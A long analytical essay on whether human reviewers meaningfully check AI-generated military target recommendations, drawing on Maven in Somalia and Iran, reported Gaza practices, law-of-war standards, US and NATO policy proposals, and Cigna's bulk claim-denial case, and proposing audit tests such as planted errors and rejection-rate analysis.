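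The risk is that reviewers will treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound. Suppose planners have 1,000 targets and five are really civilian buildings. The software flags four of the five, along with 5 percent of the correct targets, or about 50. At half an hour per file, analysts can concentrate on these 54 and finish in 27 hours, instead of the 500 hours needed for all 1,000. But the fifth building has passed an AI check, and reviewers may look at it less closely than they would have without the check. In the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students missed more errors when the software was marked as highly confident.

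The numbers are invented, and Central Command has not published real ones. The results also depend on how officers respond to a flag. If CNN's report is right, commanders had warnings about old data before the war and bypassed them, so a better warning will help only if someone has to resolve it before the strike.

Maven still can't correct the official database by itself. An analyst who sees a flag may remove a school from the current target list but leave the wrong label in the database for the next war. Something similar happened in 2019, when the analyst found the problem but the correction never reached the database. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still worry about deadly errors from old intelligence.

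### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

A single strike can't show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. Airwars tried to find out by studying Somalia, where, according to Katrina Manson's book, American special forces began using Maven's computer vision at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. Airwars had tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

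Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats the figures from The Intercept's version of the investigation. The last column shows how much each figure changed.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
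| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

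Even the higher rate of harm may be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The gap is around 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so random variation could easily produce it. The death count is even less reliable, because one strike on a crowded place can add a dozen deaths.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted restrictions from the Obama years, The Intercept (2019) reported. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that they would not harm civilians. The looser rules could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths in each one, even without the software. They were in force for about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so the comparison can't separate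 their effect from Maven's.

Commanders' haste may also have mattered. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes a 2018 strike near El Buur that killed a 22-year-old woman and her 4-year-old daughter. The military's review found that analysts were "under perceived pressure" to strike as quickly as possible and disagreed about who was in the vehicle. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

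A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months. Outsiders can't do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Pentagon may not be able to do it either. When Airwars and The Independent asked about one deadly strike, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

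Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The figures don't show that it increased harm either, but they weaken the claim that AI had already made American strikes safer, because supporting that claim would require the same missing records. They also concern an early version of Maven that identified objects in drone video, which was very different from the platform that recommended targets in Iran.

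## The military case for speed and the rules on human review

Armed forces want targeting software largely because it is fast. In March 2026 Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that AI tools let American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Several arguments for speed underlie that remark. They apply to different steps between finding a target and striking it, and some have little bearing on how long a person should review the target's file.

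### Targets that move and enemies that shoot back

Many targets move. A rocket crew can set up, fire and drive away. If it is aiming at a town, people the army is there to protect may die because approval was slow.

The cost of a delay depends on how long the target is likely to stay. If it is equally likely to leave at any moment, then

chance it is still there = *e*^(−*t* ÷ *m*)

Here *t* is the delay, *m* is the average stay, and *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a mobile launcher stays for 30 minutes on average, and a man who has gone home for the night stays for eight hours.

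| | Still there after 5 minutes | Still there after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 85% | 72% |
| Man at home | 99% | 98% |

Five extra minutes of checking would let about one launcher in eight escape, but only one in a hundred men who are at home. Most of the reported strikes on junior militants in Gaza were aimed at men at home, since the army waited for them to return there. Information about who a man is also stays accurate longer than information about where he is. An analyst can investigate whether he belongs to Hamas's military wing days before anyone knows where he will sleep, which leaves only his location and the other people in the house to check at the last minute. The risk that a target will move is a much stronger reason for fast approval when staff have never seen the target before.

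An army that is slow to approve targets may also lose its own forces. If two artillery units can find each other, the one that takes longer to approve a shot may be hit first. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Amoroso and colleagues write that the fear of falling behind already influences doctrine in the leading military powers. They regret this, but a commander who expects the enemy to decide in seconds has reason to worry about taking minutes.

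Gaza is a poor test of this argument because Hamas had no air force to race Israel's. Iran is a better test, and the result was disappointing for the attackers. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in a month, O'Connor writes, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the White House in July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

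Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the systems produce targets efficiently, but that leaves open whether hitting more of them will win the war. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) likewise calls the campaign another failure of strategic air power, despite the use of AI.

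A disappointing war doesn't show that speed was useless, since a slower campaign might have gone worse, and Maven wasn't built to choose the war's aims. But Feldstein's criticism also matters for human review, because a judgement about proportionality depends on the advantage expected from the particular attack. If commanders measure success by the number of strikes, every target seems to bring them closer to victory, and the 13,000th can seem to justify as much risk to people nearby as the first.

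### More information and more time

Software that combines data can also give an analyst more information to judge by. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that modern forces often collect more data than people alone can review, and that some armed forces, including Britain's and Japan's, have trouble recruiting and keeping staff. Target identification also has plenty of room for improvement. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

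The same research found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is only a correlation, and more capable units may do better at both. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that careful identification must make missions less successful.

More data helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can see it, so a reviewer can learn less from a recommendation built from a hundred sources than from a single photograph. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made a related point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. People on a conventional planning team have many kinds of expertise and check one another. Software may consider the same factors, but Clark thought it almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision.

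Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI that just copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

The argument most favourable to human review is that software can do the searching and leave people more time to think. Suppose twenty analysts each work ten hours a day, each file takes 50 minutes of searching and 10 minutes of review, and software then cuts the searching to 5 minutes.

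| | Files a day | Review time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 200 | 10 minutes |
| All saved time goes to checking | 200 | 55 minutes |
| All saved time goes to more targets | 800 | 10 minutes |
| Commanders ask for even more | 1,200 | 5 minutes |

The same software could produce any of the last three rows. The example also overstates the time the software saves, because analysts need extra time to check the results of a search they didn't do themselves. If tracing what the software relied on takes 15 minutes a file, the team can give a ten-minute review to 400 files rather than 800.

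Amoroso and colleagues describe an extreme case of this in nuclear early warning. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, so software that detects a launch sooner should give leaders more time to decide. But even a very accurate system may occasionally report a launch that didn't happen. Someone has to rule out a false alarm before a nuclear response, and that could take all the time the software saved.

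Militaries seem to have used much of the time they saved to generate more targets. Feldstein told Newsweek that they use these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. CSIS's figures imply a tenfold increase in first-day targets, and Bloomberg's sources said work on American target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes. If most of the saved time had gone to checking, the number of targets would have risen much less.

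But some reviews in Gaza reportedly took hours, and Central Command tightened its procedures after Minab, so commanders can spend more time on checking when they want to. Measuring how much of the saved time goes into checking overall would require figures for the minutes of human checking per target before and after an army adopted the software. The militaries concerned have not released them.

Bode also questions leaving the search to machines and the judgement to people, because human strengths may not stay the same when the job changes. An analyst who searches for evidence also learns what is missing, but one who receives finished files mostly monitors a machine, a task in which people have well-documented trouble staying vigilant.

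### What the law asks of a reviewer

The law of armed conflict sets no minimum time for reviewing a target. How much checking it requires depends on which precautions are feasible. A 1980 treaty protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A twenty-second review may be all that is feasible when an enemy crew is about to fire, but it is much harder to defend when the target is asleep and the attacker can wait.

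Lawyers judge the decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The classic case is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered his troops to devastate northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this one because the danger had looked real to him.

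This standard protects honest mistakes, as any workable law of war must, but it gives less protection to a commander who never checked the target. The duty to verify would mean very little if an attacker could satisfy it by approving whatever was on the screen and then arguing that nothing had looked wrong.

Amoroso and colleagues usefully distinguish between inherent and induced shortages of time. A missile's flight time is an inherent limit because no commander can change it. In Gaza, according to the officers' accounts that Amoroso and colleagues rely on, superiors induced the shortage by pressing staff to keep up with the software. They conclude that the reported practice violated the duty to take precautions. If the accounts are accurate, this seems right, because an army can't justify less careful checks by citing a backlog it created. The practice would also breach the IDF's own stated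 procedures.

Their next argument is weaker. They claim that because about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong, Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it was not allowed to attack, which breached the rules on distinction and proportionality. But a procedure that was right 99.9 percent of the time would also be virtually certain to produce a mistake in 10,000 strikes, and on average would produce ten. If the certainty of some error were enough, no large air campaign could be lawful. It makes more sense to ask whether a feasible check would have removed many of the errors, and when one identification in ten is wrong, it is difficult to argue that human review was unnecessary.

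The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, puts more emphasis on how armed forces manage the whole system. According to Amoroso and colleagues, its 2021 position on autonomous weapons calls for limits on how long, how widely and on what scale forces use them, and for people who can supervise them and intervene in time. That position covers weapons that apply force themselves. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the ICRC has recommended that forces using military AI more broadly review operations afterwards, and re-test or suspend a system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

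The two approaches would catch different failures. Amoroso and colleagues ask whether a reviewer could judge the target on the screen, while the reviews and re-testing advised by the ICRC would reveal a pattern of mistakes that no single reviewer could see. Lewis sided with the ICRC's approach, telling Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

Lawyers also disagree about how far to trust the people reviewing AI recommendations. Bode cites work by Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on psychological biases that can give machines more influence over a decision than the formal procedure suggests. Brian Cox, in the exchange about Israel's military lawyers, was more willing to rely on trained commanders and staff to apply the law, even without a lawyer reviewing every file. Much of this disagreement is about facts rather than law, because it depends on how often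 trained officers catch a bad recommendation when rushed.

Even a careless review may have no legal consequences. Crootof points out that people are criminally liable for a wartime act only if they acted wilfully, and that neither international nor domestic law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm. Crootof agrees with the high bar for criminal liability but wants separate ways to compensate victims, partly because the cost would give militaries a reason to prevent future accidents.

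### American rules and proposals

The main American policy on human control of weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), doesn't clearly cover tools that only recommend targets. Directive 3000.09, as it is usually called, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Maven doesn't fit that definition, because a person orders each attack.

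The directive's list of exclusions, which GlobalSpec reproduces, includes mines and unguided munitions but doesn't mention planning software, so a lawyer could try to argue that a tool that feeds targets to a guided missile is part of the weapon. Clark evidently reads the directive more narrowly, since he said that extending it to mission planning would be a "big change".

Extending the directive might not achieve much on its own, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An officer who spends twenty seconds on a file and one who spends an hour could both claim to have met the requirement.

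The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy favours speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set it out on 9 January in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth describes obstacles in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

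Delay can be a risk when troops are waiting for something useful, but testing is how an army learns that a tool is wrong one time in ten. The board's power matters for human review because Directive 3000.09 is a policy rather than a statute, so the board may be able to waive its safeguards if they slow the delivery of a system. The board can't waive the law of armed conflict, but that law sets no review time, so it does little to stop a developer from designing a very quick approval screen.

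Congress has considered putting firmer rules into law. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies, including the directive, to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The bill specifically includes target development. The Pentagon would have to write rules on overriding the software, auditing it and training its users, but the bill leaves their content to the department and calls for requirements for intervention that are "realistic and combat-effective".

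The same bill sets a goal of making new AI models available on the department's general-purpose platforms within 30 days of their public release, but it sets no minimum time for human review. A single minimum would be hard to write because a rocket launcher and an apartment block require different review times, but the bill could have required commanders to set and record their own minimums.

The Senate committee's version, approved in June, is more detailed. It would require covered systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, allow people to intervene, and record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The committee nonetheless urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the testing office that would check these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

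By mid-October the full House had passed its defense authorization bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but worries about restrictions staying in place too long. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be loosening them promptly as the software improves.

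The Foreign Policy In Focus article calls for a rule that would suspend the system in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. This would add no time to ordinary target reviews. But the military could lose a tool in the middle of a war because of a mistake the tool didn't cause, and staff might then have to plan the same strikes with less information. Limiting the suspension to comparable missions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

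### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

British policy has used similarly flexible language. A 2018 Ministry of Defence concept note, quoted by Bode, calls the ability to vary how actively operators control a system "a fundamental enabler to tempo and team effectiveness". This treats human control partly as something commanders can reduce when they need to move faster. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which leaves the degree of involvement to be decided case by case.

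NATO's 2021 principles for AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Its targeting doctrine from the same year is more useful, although it isn't specifically about AI, because it lists what staff must establish before a strike. An officer following it could reject a recommendation for a definite reason, such as a source that isn't credible.

| | Time | Information | Power to refuse |
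|---|---|---|---|
| House proposal | No minimum | Audit and traceability rules, for the Pentagon to write | Override rules, for the Pentagon to write |
| Senate committee's proposal | No minimum | Monitoring data and records of target selection | Means of intervening or stopping the system |
| NATO's targeting doctrine | No minimum; shorter procedures for urgent targets | Accurate, credible sources and positive identification | The commander decides on each strike, and attackers cancel if the facts change |

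The records in the two American proposals would help an investigator after a strike more than a reviewer before it, unless the reviewer can open them and has time to read them. The Senate's requirement for a means of stopping the system makes more sense for an autonomous weapon than for a target-recommendation tool, because a person must already approve each recommended target before a strike. Reviewers in Gaza could already reject targets, but the protocol gave them very little reason to do so.

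International texts are less developed. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on AI in the military domain. The ICRC's recommendations on re-testing and suspension come from its 2025 submission, and no state has to follow them.

### Extending meaningful human control

Campaigners developed the idea of "meaningful human control" for autonomous weapons, to distinguish real control from a person who merely presses a button. Amoroso and colleagues propose extending it to software that only gives advice. They would require decision-makers to be in a position to do four things:

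- assess whether what the software has inferred is true
- form a considered, well-informed judgement about its recommendation
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on it
- filter its information and advice, rejecting what doesn't hold up.

The check B. described would fail this test at the first step, however long it took. The proposal's main advantage over a minimum review time is that it tests what the reviewer can find out.

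To make this possible, Amoroso and colleagues want interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and flag cases where they may be relying too much on the machine. They also want commanders to define who is responsible for what, and training that teaches scepticism as well as how to operate the system. They identify an obstacle that none of the American proposals clearly addresses. Officers who have the formal power to refuse a recommendation may still be afraid to use it, because they will be blamed if they override the software and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the AI if they accept a bad recommendation.

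They would prefer a treaty but doubt that states will agree on one soon, because relations between the major powers are poor and some states have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Failing that, they suggest that each country write the requirements into its own doctrine and military manuals.

An obvious objection to the review rule is that it would slow lawful defence. In the launcher example, a compulsory ten-minute review would let more than a quarter of the launchers escape, and some of those would go on to fire. An army that adopted the rule might also lose to one that didn't, which is a serious problem for the second-best plan in particular. Amoroso and colleagues accept some loss of speed and argue that law and ethics currently require states to resist the race for speed.

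Their own distinction suggests a better answer. If the enemy sets the deadline, for example when a crew is preparing to fire, the law already allows a shorter check, and a sensible version of the proposal would too. Commanders can usually move a deadline they set themselves. Even when there is a good military reason to strike 1,000 targets on the same day, as in a surprise attack, they can check the targets in the days beforehand.

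Somebody still has to decide which targets are urgent, and a commander who wants fast approval has a reason to call them all urgent. NATO's practice of defining the urgent categories in advance would limit this if the categories are narrow. A category for launchers preparing to fire would leave most of an army's targets under the slower procedure, but a category for every suspected militant who has just arrived home would bring back the quick check B. made, listening for a man's voice.

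## How to tell a real review from a rubber stamp

The approval on file may look the same whether the officer studied a man's intercepts or only listened to his voice. Anyone judging the review afterwards needs other records, including what the screen displayed, which documents the officer opened and what anyone later learned about the strike. Armies don't always keep these records, so an investigator should ask for them early, starting with those from target development, when somebody had to establish who or what the target was.

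### What the reviewer could see

An investigator can start by using a file from the day in question to reconstruct what the reviewer saw on screen. The file should contain evidence that could have exposed a wrong recommendation, such as the intercepted messages themselves or a dated photograph. If the reviewer had only a name, a score and an approval button, that points to a rubber stamp, however long and conscientious the review was.

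To test whether reviewers could have caught their mistakes, investigators can mix files that turned out to be wrong with sound ones and give them to experienced analysts exactly as they looked at the time. If the analysts find almost none of the mistakes even with unlimited time, the original reviewers lacked information. If they find most of them, the reviewers had enough information, and the cause was probably haste, deference or instructions not to look.

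A link to the raw intelligence doesn't show that the reviewer opened it, so the investigator also needs the access logs. Even the logs can overstate or understate what the reviewer knew, because an officer may open an intercept without reading it, or may have heard its contents in a briefing that left no trace on the computer.

Gaps in a file are harder to notice than weak evidence. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how people build a story from the information they have and treat whatever is missing as if it did not exist. A file with a photograph of a building and a naval label looks complete, even if nobody has checked the label for seven years. A line saying so would at least give the reviewer a reason to ask about it.

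### Whether the reviewer formed a view first

A tool's score can anchor a reviewer's judgment, so the investigator should look for assessments that reviewers recorded before the tool displayed its score. It is a bad sign if there are none, or if reviewers almost always abandoned their assessments when the tool's score differed.

Hiding the score may not be enough to make the assessment independent. If every file in the queue is there because software flagged it, the reviewer already knows what the software recommends. A unit that wants independent judgements has to mix in files on people the software did not flag, with a safeguard so that none of them can go forward for a strike. This takes reviewers' time, but it lets the unit compare their judgements of the two groups. If reviewers judge the unflagged people to be militants about as often as the flagged ones, their judgement adds nothing.

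A reviewer's agreement can be misleading even when it is sincere. Amoroso and colleagues cite research on "selective adherence", in which people follow a machine's advice when it fits their intuitions or stereotypes. If a program flags a young man because he keeps changing phones, an analyst may find him suspicious for the same reason, and both may be wrong.

### How long the review took

Review times are most useful for showing what a reviewer had no time to do. The clearest example comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). The software checked each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed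 off.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without ever opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development, said that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. Even at five minutes a claim, 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for nearly 80 people.

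Cigna replied that PxDx simply matched codes, without AI or algorithms, and covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anybody care, and that 94 percent of the claims that went through it were paid automatically. Matching codes by computer is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna's other points are relevant to how much harm the system could do.

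The 94 percent figure reflects how the software sorted the claims, but the complaint is about how doctors handled the other 6 percent, which the software sent to them for denial. To judge the doctors, an investigator would need to know how many of those claims they decided to pay, but Cigna's reply doesn't give that number. An army could make the same mistake by counting everyone its software never flagged as evidence of careful human review.

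The 1.2 seconds do not prove that the denials were wrong. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* points out that rules linking tests to diagnoses are common, including in Medicare, the public insurance programme. It also objects that ProPublica left out clinical details of its main case, such as the diagnosis codes the doctor submitted with a vitamin D test. The patient in that case, himself a doctor, appealed twice. An outside reviewer found the test medically necessary and Cigna paid, but this one error doesn't show how many of the other denials were mistaken.

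Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using PxDx. The judge found that the policies did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

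Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Three of the patients could not show that PxDx had handled their claims, and the judge dismissed every patient's claim for unpaid benefits as it then stood. At this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' remaining allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Cigna calls ProPublica's story "misleading and inflammatory" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

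The case is still far from a verdict. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) filed by the two sides. The two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

Nobody can read a file in 1.2 seconds. Most military reviews will be harder to judge, and a long one may only mean that the officer left the file open while away from the screen. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also keep files open longer without reading any more of them.

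An investigator should look at how review times vary, as well as at the average. Reviewers who read the evidence usually take longer over a forty-page file than a one-page file, and longer over contradictory evidence than a clear photograph. If every file takes about fifteen seconds, whatever it contains, the reviewers are probably not reading the evidence.

### How often reviewers refused

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 percent of them wrong, and reviewers reject 1 percent. There are 100 errors and only 10 rejections. Even if every rejection was correct, the reviewers caught 10 of the 100 errors and approved the other 90. In general,

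highest possible catch rate = rejection rate ÷ error rate

and the result can't exceed 100 percent. The same 1 percent rejection rate could be dreadful or excellent, depending on the tool.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Most errors that reviewers could have caught |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2% | Half |
| 1% or less | All of them |

Reviewers may agree with most of a tool's recommendations because the tool is good. To check this, the investigator needs an estimate of the tool's error rate from someone other than the reviewers, ideally based on a random sample of recommendations that independent analysts have investigated from scratch. The estimate must cover the same period as the reviews, because lowering the threshold for recommending a target can make the tool much less precise within a day.

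A high rejection rate doesn't prove careful review either. Reviewers who reject 10 percent of files at random will catch only about 10 percent of the errors, although under the formula they could have caught every one. Officers also reject targets because of bad weather, a shortage of bombs or too many neighbours, and these rejections don't show that anybody questioned the target's identity. The investigator should therefore count rejections separately by reason. In a unit that followed the protocol B. described, nearly all the rejections based on identity would be of women.

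### Planting errors

An army can measure the catch rate directly by planting false targets among the files in an exercise. The exercise should use a copy of the system that cannot send anything to a pilot.

Suppose reviewers miss all 40 planted targets. Their true catch rate might not be zero, since they could have been unlucky. If they normally caught a share *p* of such errors, the chance of missing all 40 would be

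(1 − *p*)^40

At a catch rate of 2 percent, the chance of no catches in 40 tries is about 45 percent, so bad luck is a reasonable explanation. At 7.5 percent, the chance falls to about 4 percent, so the true rate is probably lower than that. Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three: if something never happens in *n* independent tries, they can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. For 40 tries, that limit is 7.5 percent.

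The rule also applies to good results. If reviewers catch all 40, their miss rate is probably below 7.5 percent. But a 7.5 percent miss rate among the roughly 3,700 people whom Lavender may have listed wrongly would still leave nearly 280 of them on the list.

The calculation is valid only if the planted errors resemble real ones and each is a separate test. Forty copies of one mistake, such as linking a phone to its previous owner, would show only whether reviewers catch that mistake. Officers who know about the exercise will probably be more careful than usual. An exercise can also be unfairly hard, so its designers should first confirm that an expert can find the errors using only what is on the reviewers' screen.

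### What happened to people who refused

Debby Day reviewed patients' cases for Cigna for nearly 15 years. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that she kept finding mistakes in files prepared by Cigna nurses, including wrong names and wrong body parts. In one file, the nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient instead of the baby. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She said that managers were not interested in the mistakes. They put her on a performance plan and warned her to work faster or risk dismissal.

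Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, but ProPublica found that they received monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who earns nothing extra for denials may still worry about coming last on the scorecard.

In a targeting unit, the investigator can compare the appraisals, transfers and shifts of officers who often refused with those of officers who rarely did. The investigator can also track what happened to rejected files. A refusal worked as it should if the file came back with new intelligence, but it only delayed the strike if the file came back unchanged and a more compliant officer approved it. An analysis of only the first decision would count that delay as a successful rejection.

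A unit may have no record of punishing anyone for rejecting targets because nobody dared to reject them. Officers can learn what superiors want without being punished, and Amoroso and colleagues suggest that subordinates copy the lenient attitudes of people they look up to. Not every punished officer is a whistleblower, since some people who reject many targets are slow or careless. The investigator should therefore check whether their refusals turned out to be right, and will probably learn more from private interviews than from personnel files.

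### Whether anyone checked after the strike

Larry Lewis, the former government adviser, considers a lack of checking afterwards the biggest risk. He told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse, and won't learn from its mistakes.

This argument is persuasive, partly because several of the other tests depend on it. Nobody can reliably estimate the tool's error rate without checking what happened, and a rejection rate means very little without that estimate. But checks after a strike can only protect people from later strikes, and they come late in a campaign that hits 1,000 targets on its first day, so they can't replace checking the evidence beforehand.

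It is a bad sign if a unit recorded whether each bomb hit the building but not whether it was the right building, or if it has nobody available to find out. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one.

An army can also do a poor job of reviewing its strikes afterwards. *Responses to Questions for the Record* (Shamsi, 2022), a set of written answers to a US Senate committee, cites a New York Times investigation that found basic flaws in how the Pentagon had dismissed claims of civilian casualties. Investigators who consult only the intelligence that led to a strike are likely to repeat its mistakes, so they need other evidence, such as interviews with survivors, hospital records or the work of local journalists.

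Investigating only complaints doesn't show how many of the other decisions were wrong. In 2023, according to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee wrote that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. So about 16 percent of all the refusals were overturned. The refusals that patients didn't appeal might have been much sounder, since people with good cases may be more likely to appeal, or they might have been just as bad. For PxDx denials, Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal.

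Survivors of an air strike have little chance to complain and may not know which country dropped the bomb. A military should therefore investigate a random sample of its strikes, including those nobody has complained about, and send the findings to the reviewers and to whoever maintains the target database.

### Remedies and what they cost

The remedies below address different problems. The judgements about felt responsibility are tentative, because nobody has tested these remedies on officers who approve real strikes.

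| Remedy | Effect on errors | Effect on felt responsibility | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap on files | Helps if the file contains usable evidence | May slow the drift into routine | Fewer targets, or more staff |
| Written reason | Probably helps | Probably strengthens it | A few minutes per file |
| Second independent reviewer | Helps if they use different evidence | May weaken it | Up to twice the staff |
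| Hidden score | Helps if the reviewer can judge without it | May strengthen it | Loses a guide to weak cases |
| Automatic check of maps and no-strike lists | Helps with known places | None, or may weaken it | Upkeep and false alarms |

With a cap of 40 files in a ten-hour day, a reviewer has 15 minutes for each file, and an army with 1,000 targets a day needs 25 reviewers. The cap would not have helped an officer who had only a voice to check. A cap could also be dangerous in a war against a stronger enemy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use against a country like China, given the pace and scale of such a war. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm was supposed to work in both kinds of war. A narrow exemption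 from the cap for enemy weapons about to fire would meet much of Deptula's objection.

A less time-consuming check is to require a written reason for each approval. At two minutes each, reasons for 1,000 approvals a day would take about 33 hours of staff time. The reviewer should have to name a particular piece of evidence, such as a call in which the target discussed his unit, because "meets the criteria" could go into any file. Reviewers in a hurry will copy and paste, but an auditor can easily search for identical sentences. The flight-simulator experiment on accountability gives some support for requiring written reasons.

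Having to write a reason may also make the decision feel more like the reviewer's own. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that moral deskilling can occur even if AI makes officers' decisions more accurate, and they want military training to address overreliance. They do not measure this effect. If they are right, a low error rate alone would not show that a unit's reviewers had kept their moral skills.

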